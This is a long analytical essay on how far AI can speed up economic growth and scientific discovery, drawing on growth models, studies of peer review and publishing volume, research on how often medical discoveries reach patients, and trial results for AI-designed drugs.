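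The forecasts come from a simulation in which automation produces more ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. It runs at two speeds. On the slow path, machines across the economy go on improving as they have since 1950. On the fast path they improve everywhere at the rate seen in the computer industry. The latest figures found are in slides for a talk that Chad Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave in May:

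| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | Rises from 2.0% to 3.0% over several decades | Reaches 13% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | About 4% higher after 20 years, 15% after 40 | 3.2 times as high by about 2040 |

The authors describe the two paths as extremes, with the truth likely to lie somewhere in the wide range between them. Chad Jones's slides from February showed only one path, with income 4% above trend after 20 years and 19% above after 40. By the end of March, the same model had a second path in which growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, which weakens the case for citing weak links as a reason to expect little from AI before then.

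The long run is even less certain. In the March version, growth explodes if a measure of feedback, Φ, is above 1. Φ is 0.95 on the slow path and 2.06 on the fast path. Growth would eventually settle at 19% a year with a Φ of 0.95 and at 9% with a Φ of 0.90, so a small error in the inputs greatly changes the long-run rate. That rate also depends heavily on whether the last few per cent of tasks are ever automated, and if 3% never are, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year. On the slow path, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures which of these futures they were in.

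One of those inputs, the estimate of how fast automation has spread, is weak. To get it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". With ChatGPT's figures, they find that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true automation rate is half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

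Their historical analysis supports the point about breadth. They estimate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since. The support is weaker than that figure suggests, because in February they had put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

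### How much to trust the bottleneck parameter

In Benjamin Jones's model, the maximum speedup depends heavily on θ. With *s* at one third and no new tasks automated, infinitely productive machines speed up progress 1.8-fold at θ = −2, 2.25-fold at θ = −1, and 7.6-fold at θ = −0.25. At θ = 0, the speedup has no limit.

Jones's value of −1 comes from a 2019 study in which Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found it below zero in every one, with a median of about −1. But the study looked at how results vary with the people on a team, and Jones applies the estimate to changes in machines. People also differ far less from one another than an AI model of 2026 differs from a pocket calculator. A curve that fits the range of human ability may have a different shape a hundred or a million times beyond it.

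Jones argues that this also holds for large changes, citing tools that already outperform people by huge multiples. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that much faster. Chad Jones makes a similar point about computing: a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

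The fact that we have not become 100 million times richer is almost no evidence about whether θ is −1 or 0. Computers earn 3 to 4% of US business income, and a 100-million-fold improvement in something with that share would only about double output even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling.

The change in computers' share of income is more informative. If θ were 0, cheaper computing alone would leave that share unchanged, and computers taking on new tasks would raise it. Jones and Tonetti show that it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers took on many new tasks during that period. We would expect such a fall if computing substitutes poorly for everything else. They also cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, which in their model is an upper limit for σ.

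This evidence means θ is probably below zero, but its exact value is uncertain. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring it directly by breaking real research projects into small tasks, varying how well people or AI do some of them, and observing how each project's result changes. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI models try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already has 8,316 separately graded tasks that could be used for this.

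### Two objections

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In their simulation, a new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. But whoever fixes a bottleneck stands to earn a great deal, so companies would aim their research at the weak links. Coey also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population, and notes that AI may make research itself more productive in ways that cannot be seen in data from past decades.

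Coey wrote on 11 March, before Jones and Tonetti added the fast path. That path partly addresses the objection because machines improve more quickly on it, but ideas still follow the same fixed pattern, so the point about aiming research at bottlenecks stands. How much that point matters depends on why a link is weak. If engineers have neglected a task because it was never worth automating, money and AI will probably fix it. Research helps much less when a task is slow because the law requires a person's signature, or because a material has to spend ten years outdoors before anyone knows how it weathers.

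Digital workers fit easily into Benjamin Jones's model, where they would lower ρ, the fraction of tasks that people keep. In that sense, Coey disagrees with the economists less about the formula than about which row of the table the world will reach, and when. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

A 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with Chad Jones's 13%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will beat people at whichever of these tasks growth needs. It also notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show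 much effect from today's AI.

The point about the data is fair. The forecast about robots rests on AI's rapid gains on cognitive benchmarks and some promising results on dexterity, and the author simply asserts that the same pattern will hold for physical work. The author also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This does not follow, because the author expects energy to become a weak link instead, and σ would still determine how tightly power stations limit growth.

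### Google DeepMind in October and November 2026

AI companies are a good place to look for these effects because much of their research happens on computers. In October 2026, Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

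Benjamin Jones's formula makes this less surprising. If the remaining 12% of code changes mean, very roughly, that AI has taken over 12% of human research tasks, with machine productivity unchanged, then progress would speed up by about 9% using the values in the table above. That would be hard to spot in the index. The estimate leaves out AI's help with the other 88%, so the true effect could be larger. But writing code is only one part of AI research, and faster coding does not supply the computing power to train a model.

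In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. AI may have contributed more to the newest models than to the ones behind the October figures, and a company can release models more often without each year's progress growing. AI research may also be getting harder, and the index might have slowed without AI's help. The index could be steady either because AI contributed nothing or because it made up for the rising difficulty. DeepMind could distinguish between these explanations by giving similar research projects to teams with and without AI agents and comparing how long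 they take.

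## Choosing among more discoveries than anyone can follow up

Even if the later stages can handle only a fixed number of discoveries, a larger supply could raise the gains by letting developers choose better ones. The argument's fourth premise is that this improvement is too small to make up for the limit on how many they can handle.

### What a larger pool is worth

Suppose that the quality of discoveries follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that a laboratory can develop only one of them. The standard deviation measures how widely quality varies, and about one discovery in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the laboratory could always identify the best discovery, its pick would average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean from a pool of 10, 2.51 from a pool of 100 and 3.24 from a pool of 1,000.

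Nobody can see quality in advance, though, so a laboratory develops whatever scores highest on some screening measure, such as an expert's rating or a computer's prediction of how tightly a molecule will bind. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the laboratory's choice equals the expected quality of a perfect judge's choice multiplied by the correlation between score and true quality.

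| Size of pool | Perfect judgement | Correlation of 0.9 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 |

A laboratory with good judgement and 10 candidates does better than one with poor judgement and 1,000. At a correlation of 0.3, the second laboratory would need roughly 300,000 candidates to catch up. If a laboratory with poor judgement has 100 candidates, finding another 900 raises the expected quality from 0.75 to 0.97, whereas improving the correlation to 0.9 raises it to 2.26.

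The same reasoning applies to the country that can bring only fifty drugs a year into use. If it picks them from 5,000 candidates instead of 500, their average quality rises by 0.82 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.9 and by 0.27 when it is 0.3.

How much this helps depends on how much a standard deviation of quality changes a discovery's value. Discoveries probably vary enormously in value, with a few worth more than all the rest together, and this favours the optimists. Suppose each standard deviation multiplies value by ten. Increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 discoveries then multiplies the value of a typical choice (the geometric mean) by 4.6 with good judgement and by 1.7 with poor judgement. Gains still grow by less than the number of discoveries, but a 4.6-fold gain is not a failure. For gains to keep pace with a tenfold rise in discoveries, each standard deviation would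 have to multiply value by about 33, even with good judgement.

### When the extra candidates are worse

These figures are based on the assumption that the new candidates are as good on average as the old ones. The new ones may well be worse, because AI makes it easy to try ideas that nobody would have bothered with before.

Suppose a test passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. In a pool of 1,000 candidates of which 10% are good, it passes 80 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 64% of those that pass are good. Now suppose AI adds 9,000 candidates, all of them bad. The test still passes the same 80 good candidates, but it also passes 495 bad ones, so only 14% of those that pass are good. A laboratory that can follow up ten of the candidates that pass would find, on average, 6.4 good ones from the small pool and 1.4 from the large one.

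In this example, a larger supply of discoveries leads to smaller gains, a stronger result than the argument needs. Gains shrink only because the laboratory cannot tell the new candidates from the old, since otherwise it would ignore the 9,000 new ones and lose nothing.

Better testing also helps. A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the share of good candidates among those that pass from 14% to 72%, but it would also reject a fifth of the good candidates that passed the first test. The laboratory could get back to 64% with a single test only if that test passed fewer than 1 in 200 bad candidates. Whether it can afford either option depends on the field, since a physical experiment costs far more than running a program.

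Careless use of AI can make the tests less reliable. In a letter to two US senators, *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) report serious errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. One common error was to include the test data in the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose COVID-19, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

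Mathematics largely avoids this problem. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, an AI system that writes proofs for software to check, and the software accepts practically no false ones. But a correct result can still be unimportant. The 2027 submission policies of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, describe correctness as mostly objective and significance as entirely subjective. Where computers can check correctness, choosing well depends on how strongly people's first impressions of a result correlate with its eventual importance, which nobody knows.

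### The production-progress paradox

Scientists had more papers than they could read long before AI wrote any. The number published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures, progress stayed constant or slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox" in *Could AI slow science?*. They compare speeding up research with AI to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is holding up the traffic.

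They cite five kinds of evidence:

- Disruptive papers, which later researchers cite without also citing the work that came before, are a shrinking share of the total, though their number has stayed roughly constant.
- The number of different phrases in the titles of papers, a rough guide to how many new ideas there are, stopped growing in the early 2000s.
- Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in research.
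- In 1970, 90% of Nobel-winning work was less than 20 years old. By 2015 this had fallen to 50%.
- Each researcher contributes less than before to economic growth, and also to improvements in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

All of these measures have weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that changing citation habits could explain the fall in disruptiveness, and that the measure does not count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. The Nobel measures are limited because the committees give out about the same number of prizes every year. If more discoveries deserved a prize, the queue would get longer and the winning work older, even if science were speeding up. The figures on output per researcher are also disputed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) notes that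 some economists think the measurement is flawed or that ideas are getting cheaper to produce, and that others dispute these objections.

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that progress has slowed relative to the number of papers, researchers and dollars, but less sure whether it has slowed in absolute terms. The relative decline shows that papers and progress can grow at very different rates, but not that poor selection is the reason.

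One explanation involves how researchers choose papers, since they can read only so many a year. Johan Chu and James Evans, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, argue that when a field publishes too many papers, researchers fall back on the ones that are already famous, and new ideas can't gather enough readers to become famous too. Universities add to the problem by rewarding the number of papers, which discourages risky projects that may produce only one after years of work. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the particle named after him, said he would not get a job in modern academia because he would not be considered productive enough.

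The main rival explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can explain only part of the slowdown, since new fields such as genetics and computer science keep bringing new easy problems. If attention is the limit, a flood of AI-written papers will slow progress further, but if the remaining problems are harder, science needs AI that can solve hard problems. Totals for the whole of science can't show which explanation is right, because the number of papers and the difficulty of the remaining problems could both have risen throughout the century. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their letter that the gap opened before AI was in wide use, so AI did not cause it, though it could widen it.

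### What changes when scientists use AI

The largest study of AI's own effect on science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers (0.75%) whose titles and abstracts indicated that the research had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

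These comparisons are between people who chose to use AI and people who did not. Ambitious, well-funded scientists may both publish more and try new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues found that the gap persists among scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause. The size of the gap also depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Kapoor and Narayanan's letter, reported 67% more papers, three times the citations and a four-year lead.

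Hao and colleagues' more important finding for choosing among discoveries is that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. They mapped papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, and found that batches of AI papers extended 4.63% less far from their centre than batches of other papers. Papers citing the same piece of AI research were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same topic without building on each other's results. If discoveries cluster like this, many in a pool of 1,000 will be near-copies, leaving fewer distinct ones to choose from.

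However, a narrowing of 4.63% is small, and it compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so the figure does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Some of the similarity among AI papers may also come from shared vocabulary, because two abstracts that both mention neural networks will look alike even if one is about tumours and the other about earthquakes. The later work that grew out of a single AI paper also covered a slightly wider range of topics than the work that grew out of a single non-AI paper.

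Most of the data also predate chatbots. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a blog commentary on the study, argues that language models will make the narrowing worse because they are good at reproducing genres. Its example is the survey experiment in political science, now a standard recipe for getting published. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, has suggested that one academic could write thousands of empirical papers a year with Anthropic's coding agent. He used it to replicate one of his own papers. The worry about recipes is reasonable, and academics followed them before AI. But the commentary also calls language models remarkably poor at producing useful novelty, which is hard to reconcile with the agents that found an undescribed enzyme system in phage DNA.

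There is better causal evidence for one tool, AlphaFold, and it points the other way. AlphaFold provided predicted structures for a huge number of proteins whose shapes nobody had worked out. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared research on those proteins with research on proteins whose structures were already known. Basic research on the newly covered proteins rose by 15 to 40% relative to the others, so AlphaFold drew scientists towards neglected subjects.

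The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of data on a topic best predicts whether scientists use AI to study it. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, and researchers moved into those areas. So whether AI narrows science may depend on whether it analyses existing data or produces new data. But Hill and Stein have found no sign so far that early-stage drug developers are targeting the newly covered proteins.

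### Well-written papers and overworked reviewers

Editors and reviewers can't study every paper closely, so they rely partly on quick cues, and good writing used to be one of them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether that cue still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To find those written with a language model's help, they searched the abstracts for word choices characteristic of such models.

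After researchers began using language models, their output rose relative to that of similar researchers who had not. The increase was 36% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences and humanities). Researchers with Asian names gained the most, probably because writing in English had taken many of them longer.

Kusumegi and colleagues then compared the complexity of each paper's writing with whether a journal or conference had accepted it. More complex writing went with a higher chance of acceptance for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal. An editor who still takes sophisticated prose as a good sign will therefore pick worse papers from the AI-assisted pile than an editor who ignores it. In terms of the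 screening score, that one cue's correlation with quality has turned negative while the pool is growing.

The reversal concerns differences among AI-assisted papers, so it does not mean that they are worse on average. The study also does not establish cause, as its authors acknowledge. They date a researcher's adoption of AI from the first paper in which they detect it, and a productive year gives them more chances to detect it. Acceptance by mid-2024 is also a rough measure of quality for a paper posted only months earlier, although the reversal remains when they account for the month of posting.

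Editors could correct for the change if they knew which papers AI had helped to write, but authors have good reason not to tell them. Castellacci and colleagues cite findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose any use of a language model, and that disclosure lowers a paper's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They compare this to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad and sellers of good ones lose out. They also cite an audit that found one invented reference for every 277 medical papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Invented references are still rare, but reviewers now have to consider checking for them.

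Meanwhile, monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv therefore introduced a temporary limit, which the blogger telescoper (2026) gives as two papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large teams can take turns. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

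Journals have the same trouble. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, computational biologist Stephen Turner (2026) describes receiving a rejection letter saying that the journal had too few reviewers to consider his paper. He also mentions reviewing 13 manuscripts in six months for a single journal. An editorial in *Science*, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), attributes new bottlenecks to AI-generated papers, because publishers need people to check them, which makes publishing slower and more expensive. Anyone can still read Turner's paper as a preprint, but without an expert reviewer's opinion on whether it is worth reading.

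Reviewing capacity can grow, however. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the association also tripled the committee that oversees reviewing, to 28,000 people, so there were more committee members per paper than before. Reviewing skill is harder to expand. ICLR points out that a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts, and that beginners may miss common mistakes or misjudge how new a finding is.

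Some of the extra papers appear to be weaker, judging by ICLR's own figures. For about 20% of the submissions to its 2026 conference, none of the authors was on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Yet many were excellent, so rejecting the whole group would have been a mistake. For 2027, ICLR is allowing new authors one paper of this kind each and everyone else no more than 20 papers in total. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 in 2026, so most of the reduction will probably come from the limit on new authors. An advantage of such limits is that they make authors choose among their own papers, and authors usually know which is best.

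It is hard to tell how much of the growth in submissions is due to AI. ICLR says that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute much. The sudden acceleration in arXiv submissions since 2024 is more suggestive of AI's influence, and Boboris attributes part of it to AI, but the timing is the main evidence. The number of submissions is also a poor measure of discoveries. If AI lets people split one result into three papers, reviewers' work triples without any additional discoveries.

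### Letting AI do the choosing

AI can also help scientists choose what to read. Agrawal and colleagues point to tools that summarise new research and help scientists decide which papers to read first. There is some evidence that AI helps people find neglected work. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv papers that people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google. Bing users began to open more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations, whereas Chu and Evans had expected a flood of papers to push readers towards famous ones. Citations shifted in a similar way. Researchers who adopted language models became 11.9% more likely to cite books than those who did not, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and no more famous. These adopters chose to use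 AI, so the comparison does not prove that AI caused the shift in citations.

AI can also rank candidates before anyone pays to test them, which economists call *prioritised search*. A model predicts each candidate's chance of success and what a success would be worth. The laboratory tests the most promising candidate first, works down the list and stops when the next test would cost more than it is likely to return. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises work by Agrawal and co-authors showing that better predictions can make such a search shorter and cheaper.

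Prioritising candidates can make a poor pool worth searching. Suppose a test costs $1 million, a success is worth $20 million and 1% of candidates are good. Testing a random candidate returns $200,000 on average, which is less than the test costs. If AI first screens the pool with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, about 14% of the candidates that pass are good, and testing one of them returns about $2.8 million on average. Most of the candidates that pass are still bad, which would be a drawback if the laboratory had a better pool to test, but here its only alternative is to have no project.

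If AI makes the pool ten times larger and also improves judgement, the gains can be large. Going from 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.3 to 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.9 raises the expected quality of the best-looking candidate from 0.75 to 2.92 standard deviations, though almost all of that improvement depends on the better judgement.

The evidence that AI judges research well is limited and uneven. MIT said in a May 2025 statement, *Assuring an accurate research record*, that it had no confidence in the data or findings of Aidan Toner-Rodgers's much-discussed paper on AI in materials science, so that paper can't be used as evidence. In drug research, Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies in which AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs and for firms with enough expertise to weed out false positives, so a firm's own expertise matters even when AI does the ranking.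 *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports problems with the existing tools for judging papers. ICLR says that current AI systems also seem to have poor taste in research questions, even when their results are correct.

AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so using several would help less than if their mistakes were independent. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of leading models from four companies, in which the models' errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8. Suppose each AI reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality. The average score of four such reviewers would have a correlation of 0.53 with true quality if their errors were independent, but only 0.32 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8 with one another. Nobody has shown that AI models' errors are this strongly correlated when they judge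 research papers. If they are, adding a human reviewer who is no better than the AI but makes different mistakes would help more than adding three more AI models.

AI can also combine results from distant fields, which might turn many minor discoveries into a few important ones, but companies will not necessarily use it that way. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations are harder to get right but earn more, until a rival brings out something better. AI makes these combinations easier, but it also makes rivals faster, so each success earns money for a shorter time. Under certain conditions, firms choose more distant combinations as AI takes over the first research tasks, then closer ones once it has taken over enough of them. Knowledge can still grow faster in that later phase, because the smaller advances come more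 often. The model probably overstates how often, because research effort in it is a geometric mean of research tasks, which is the case in Benjamin Jones's formula with no ceiling.

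## Testing whether a discovery works

Even when a laboratory ranks its candidates well, someone still has to test whether the best ones work. The time and money this takes vary enormously. Software can check a fully written-out proof in minutes or hours, and a chemist may need a few days to make and identify a new crystal. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases of human trials, including the cost of failures and of capital.

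How hard it is to test a discovery depends mostly on how closely a cheap test resembles real use. The proof a computer checks is the same proof that appears in a journal. A chemist can learn a good deal about a tonne of a new crystal from a gram of it, though not how it will hold up after ten years in a battery. A drug that works in a dish or a mouse may do nothing in a person, so developers have to test it on people, which requires volunteers, a regulator's permission and enough time for the disease to run its course.

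Patients also differ from one another, which makes a drug's effect hard to see. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, patients' results have a standard deviation of σ, and the drug shifts the average result by δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

patients. A drug that shifts results by half a standard deviation needs 64 patients per group, and one that shifts them by a tenth needs 1,600. A more effective drug is therefore much cheaper to test for benefit. It is no cheaper to test for rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes 1 patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however good the drug is.

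### What became of 101 promising papers

The best-known study of how often medical discoveries survive this process is *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis. They searched six major basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983 and picked out 101 papers that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each one by October 2002.

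| Outcome by October 2002 | Number out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use | 1 |

Most of the losses came before any randomised trial. Of the 27 technologies that got that far, 19 had at least one favourable trial. That is a good rate, but one success among several trials was enough to count. A technology with no published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. Technologies moved into human testing about eight times faster when one of the paper's authors worked in industry.

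Two decades may be too short a time to judge, because even successful treatments take a long time to develop. In a 2008 follow-up in *Science*, quoted at length on the blog Science-Based Medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three co-authors examined treatments that each had at least one study claiming that it worked, published between 1990 and 2004 and cited more than 1,000 times. The median time from the first paper or patent describing the substance to the first of these studies was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

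That median of 24 years includes treatments that later trials fully or partly refuted. Those had taken a median of 44 years, against about 17 for the rest, so 17 years is a better guide for treatments that held up. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits from them. These figures only cover the time until a famous study, and doctors may take years more to adopt its recommendations. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found few of them comparable, because they measured different things from different starting points.

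Cancer research has done somewhat better on a similar count. In *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (2021), Waters and Prasad searched for cancer papers from 1999 to 2009 that described an experimental treatment with words such as "breakthrough" or "highly promising". They found 88 papers making 70 distinct claims. By June 2020, doctors were using treatments based on 12 of these claims, or 17%. Only 5 of the 12 approved treatments had been shown to extend patients' lives, and the median gain was 2.8 months.

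The 17% probably overstates how often a new discovery succeeds. Of the 17 papers whose treatments succeeded, 5 appeared less than a year before approval, when the drugs had nearly finished testing. For the same reason, Waters and Prasad's median of 4.4 years from claim to adoption is a poor measure of how long a discovery takes.

### False promises and neglected truths

A treatment counts as a failure of translation only if it would have worked but never reached patients. The 2003 study does not separate such treatments from ones that would never have worked, but its figures allow a rough estimate.

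Of the 96 technologies without a licence, 8 had gone through randomised trials without a favourable result. Another 14 had a favourable trial, assuming that all 5 licensed technologies were among the 19 with favourable trials. The other 74 had no published randomised trial. If those 74 had been licensed at the same rate as the 27 with published trials, about 14 of them would have been licensed.

That sounds too high because developers presumably tested the technologies that looked best, but they may not have been good at choosing. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) describes a study of 1,026 potential stroke drugs tested in animals. The drugs that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as the drugs that did not. If the same was true of the 101 technologies, the untested ones were not obviously worse than the tested ones.

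Replication results suggest a lower number. Begley and Ellis (2012) reported in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark papers and succeeded with 6. At that rate, only about 8 of the 74 untested technologies rested on a solid finding, and some of those would still have failed in people. Amgen did not name the papers at the time, so outsiders could not check its work. The papers also came from a different field and period than the technologies.

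Neglected treatments that would have worked were therefore probably a small minority of the 96, perhaps a tenth. Most of the rest would not have worked, and a faster or larger testing system would only have shown this sooner. But only 5 technologies got a licence, so if even 8 good ones were lost, developers missed more good treatments than they delivered. If AI produces more papers of the same quality as the 101, most of the failures will be treatments that don't work, but the number of good treatments lost could also rise.

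Lack of direct clinical use is weak evidence that a discovery was false or wasted. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) reports that clinical trials or guidelines cited 30.4% of 1995 papers on people within 20 years, and 14.1% of those on fundamental research. Four 1984 papers on the body's daily clock led to the 2017 Nobel Prize in medicine, though no trial or guideline had cited any of them. They led to a great deal of further research, which a count of direct citations misses.

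Hutchins and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a clinical trial would eventually cite a paper, using only the paper's subject matter and its first two years of citations. The model was right 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for one that always answered "no", and it also beat scientists who had rated the papers' clinical impact. It may have learned to recognise good findings, which would help identify true findings that have been neglected. But it may instead have learned which findings attract early attention and therefore get tested, which wouldn't help with neglected ones.

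### AI-designed drugs in human trials

AI-designed drugs have been in trials long enough for some early counts. In Phase I, developers give a drug to 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and in Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

The figures most people quote come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which looked at companies founded around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney research, gives the raw counts as 21 successes among 24 drugs in Phase I and 4 among 10 in Phase II. A newer count from the research firm IQVIA, reported in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland,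 2026), compares AI-enabled drugs from small companies with other drugs from similar companies over the latest three years.

| | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused companies (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 88% | 40% |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies (Roland) | 75% | Same as similar companies |
| Industry norm | 40–65%, or about 70% | 29–40% |

Estimates of normal drug success rates differ, and the choice of estimate affects how AI drugs compare. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a current Phase II average of 29% from the data company PitchBook, which would put AI drugs ahead in Phase II as well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, which would shrink AI's lead there. With so few AI drugs tested, chance could also explain much of the difference. The 95%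 confidence interval is about 69% to 96% for the Phase I result (21 out of 24) and about 17% to 69% for the Phase II result (4 out of 10). The Phase II result is therefore compatible with AI having nearly halved the success rate or more than doubled it.

Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, explain the pattern by what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, meaning whether the body absorbs it, how long it lasts and whether it is toxic. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps patients. AI seems to have improved molecules without yet improving the choice of target. They warn that the evidence does not prove this, because companies announce successes more readily than failures, and AI companies have tended to choose well-understood targets, which are safer whether or not AI is used. Such targets should also do better than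 average in Phase II, which makes the result there a little disappointing.

More drugs passing Phase I would be a real gain if they did no worse in later trials. Roland points out that if AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase I, their Phase II success rate would have dropped, and it has not. Success rates for the whole industry did not change from the year before.

By late 2026 no regulator had given full approval in the US to a drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November. Three drugs are furthest along:

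| Drug | Disease | Target | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | TYK2, proven by an earlier drug | FDA review | Decision due by mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | TSLP, proven by an earlier drug | Two Phase III trials of 786 people each | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | TNIK, new | Phase III trial of about 320 people | October 2029 |

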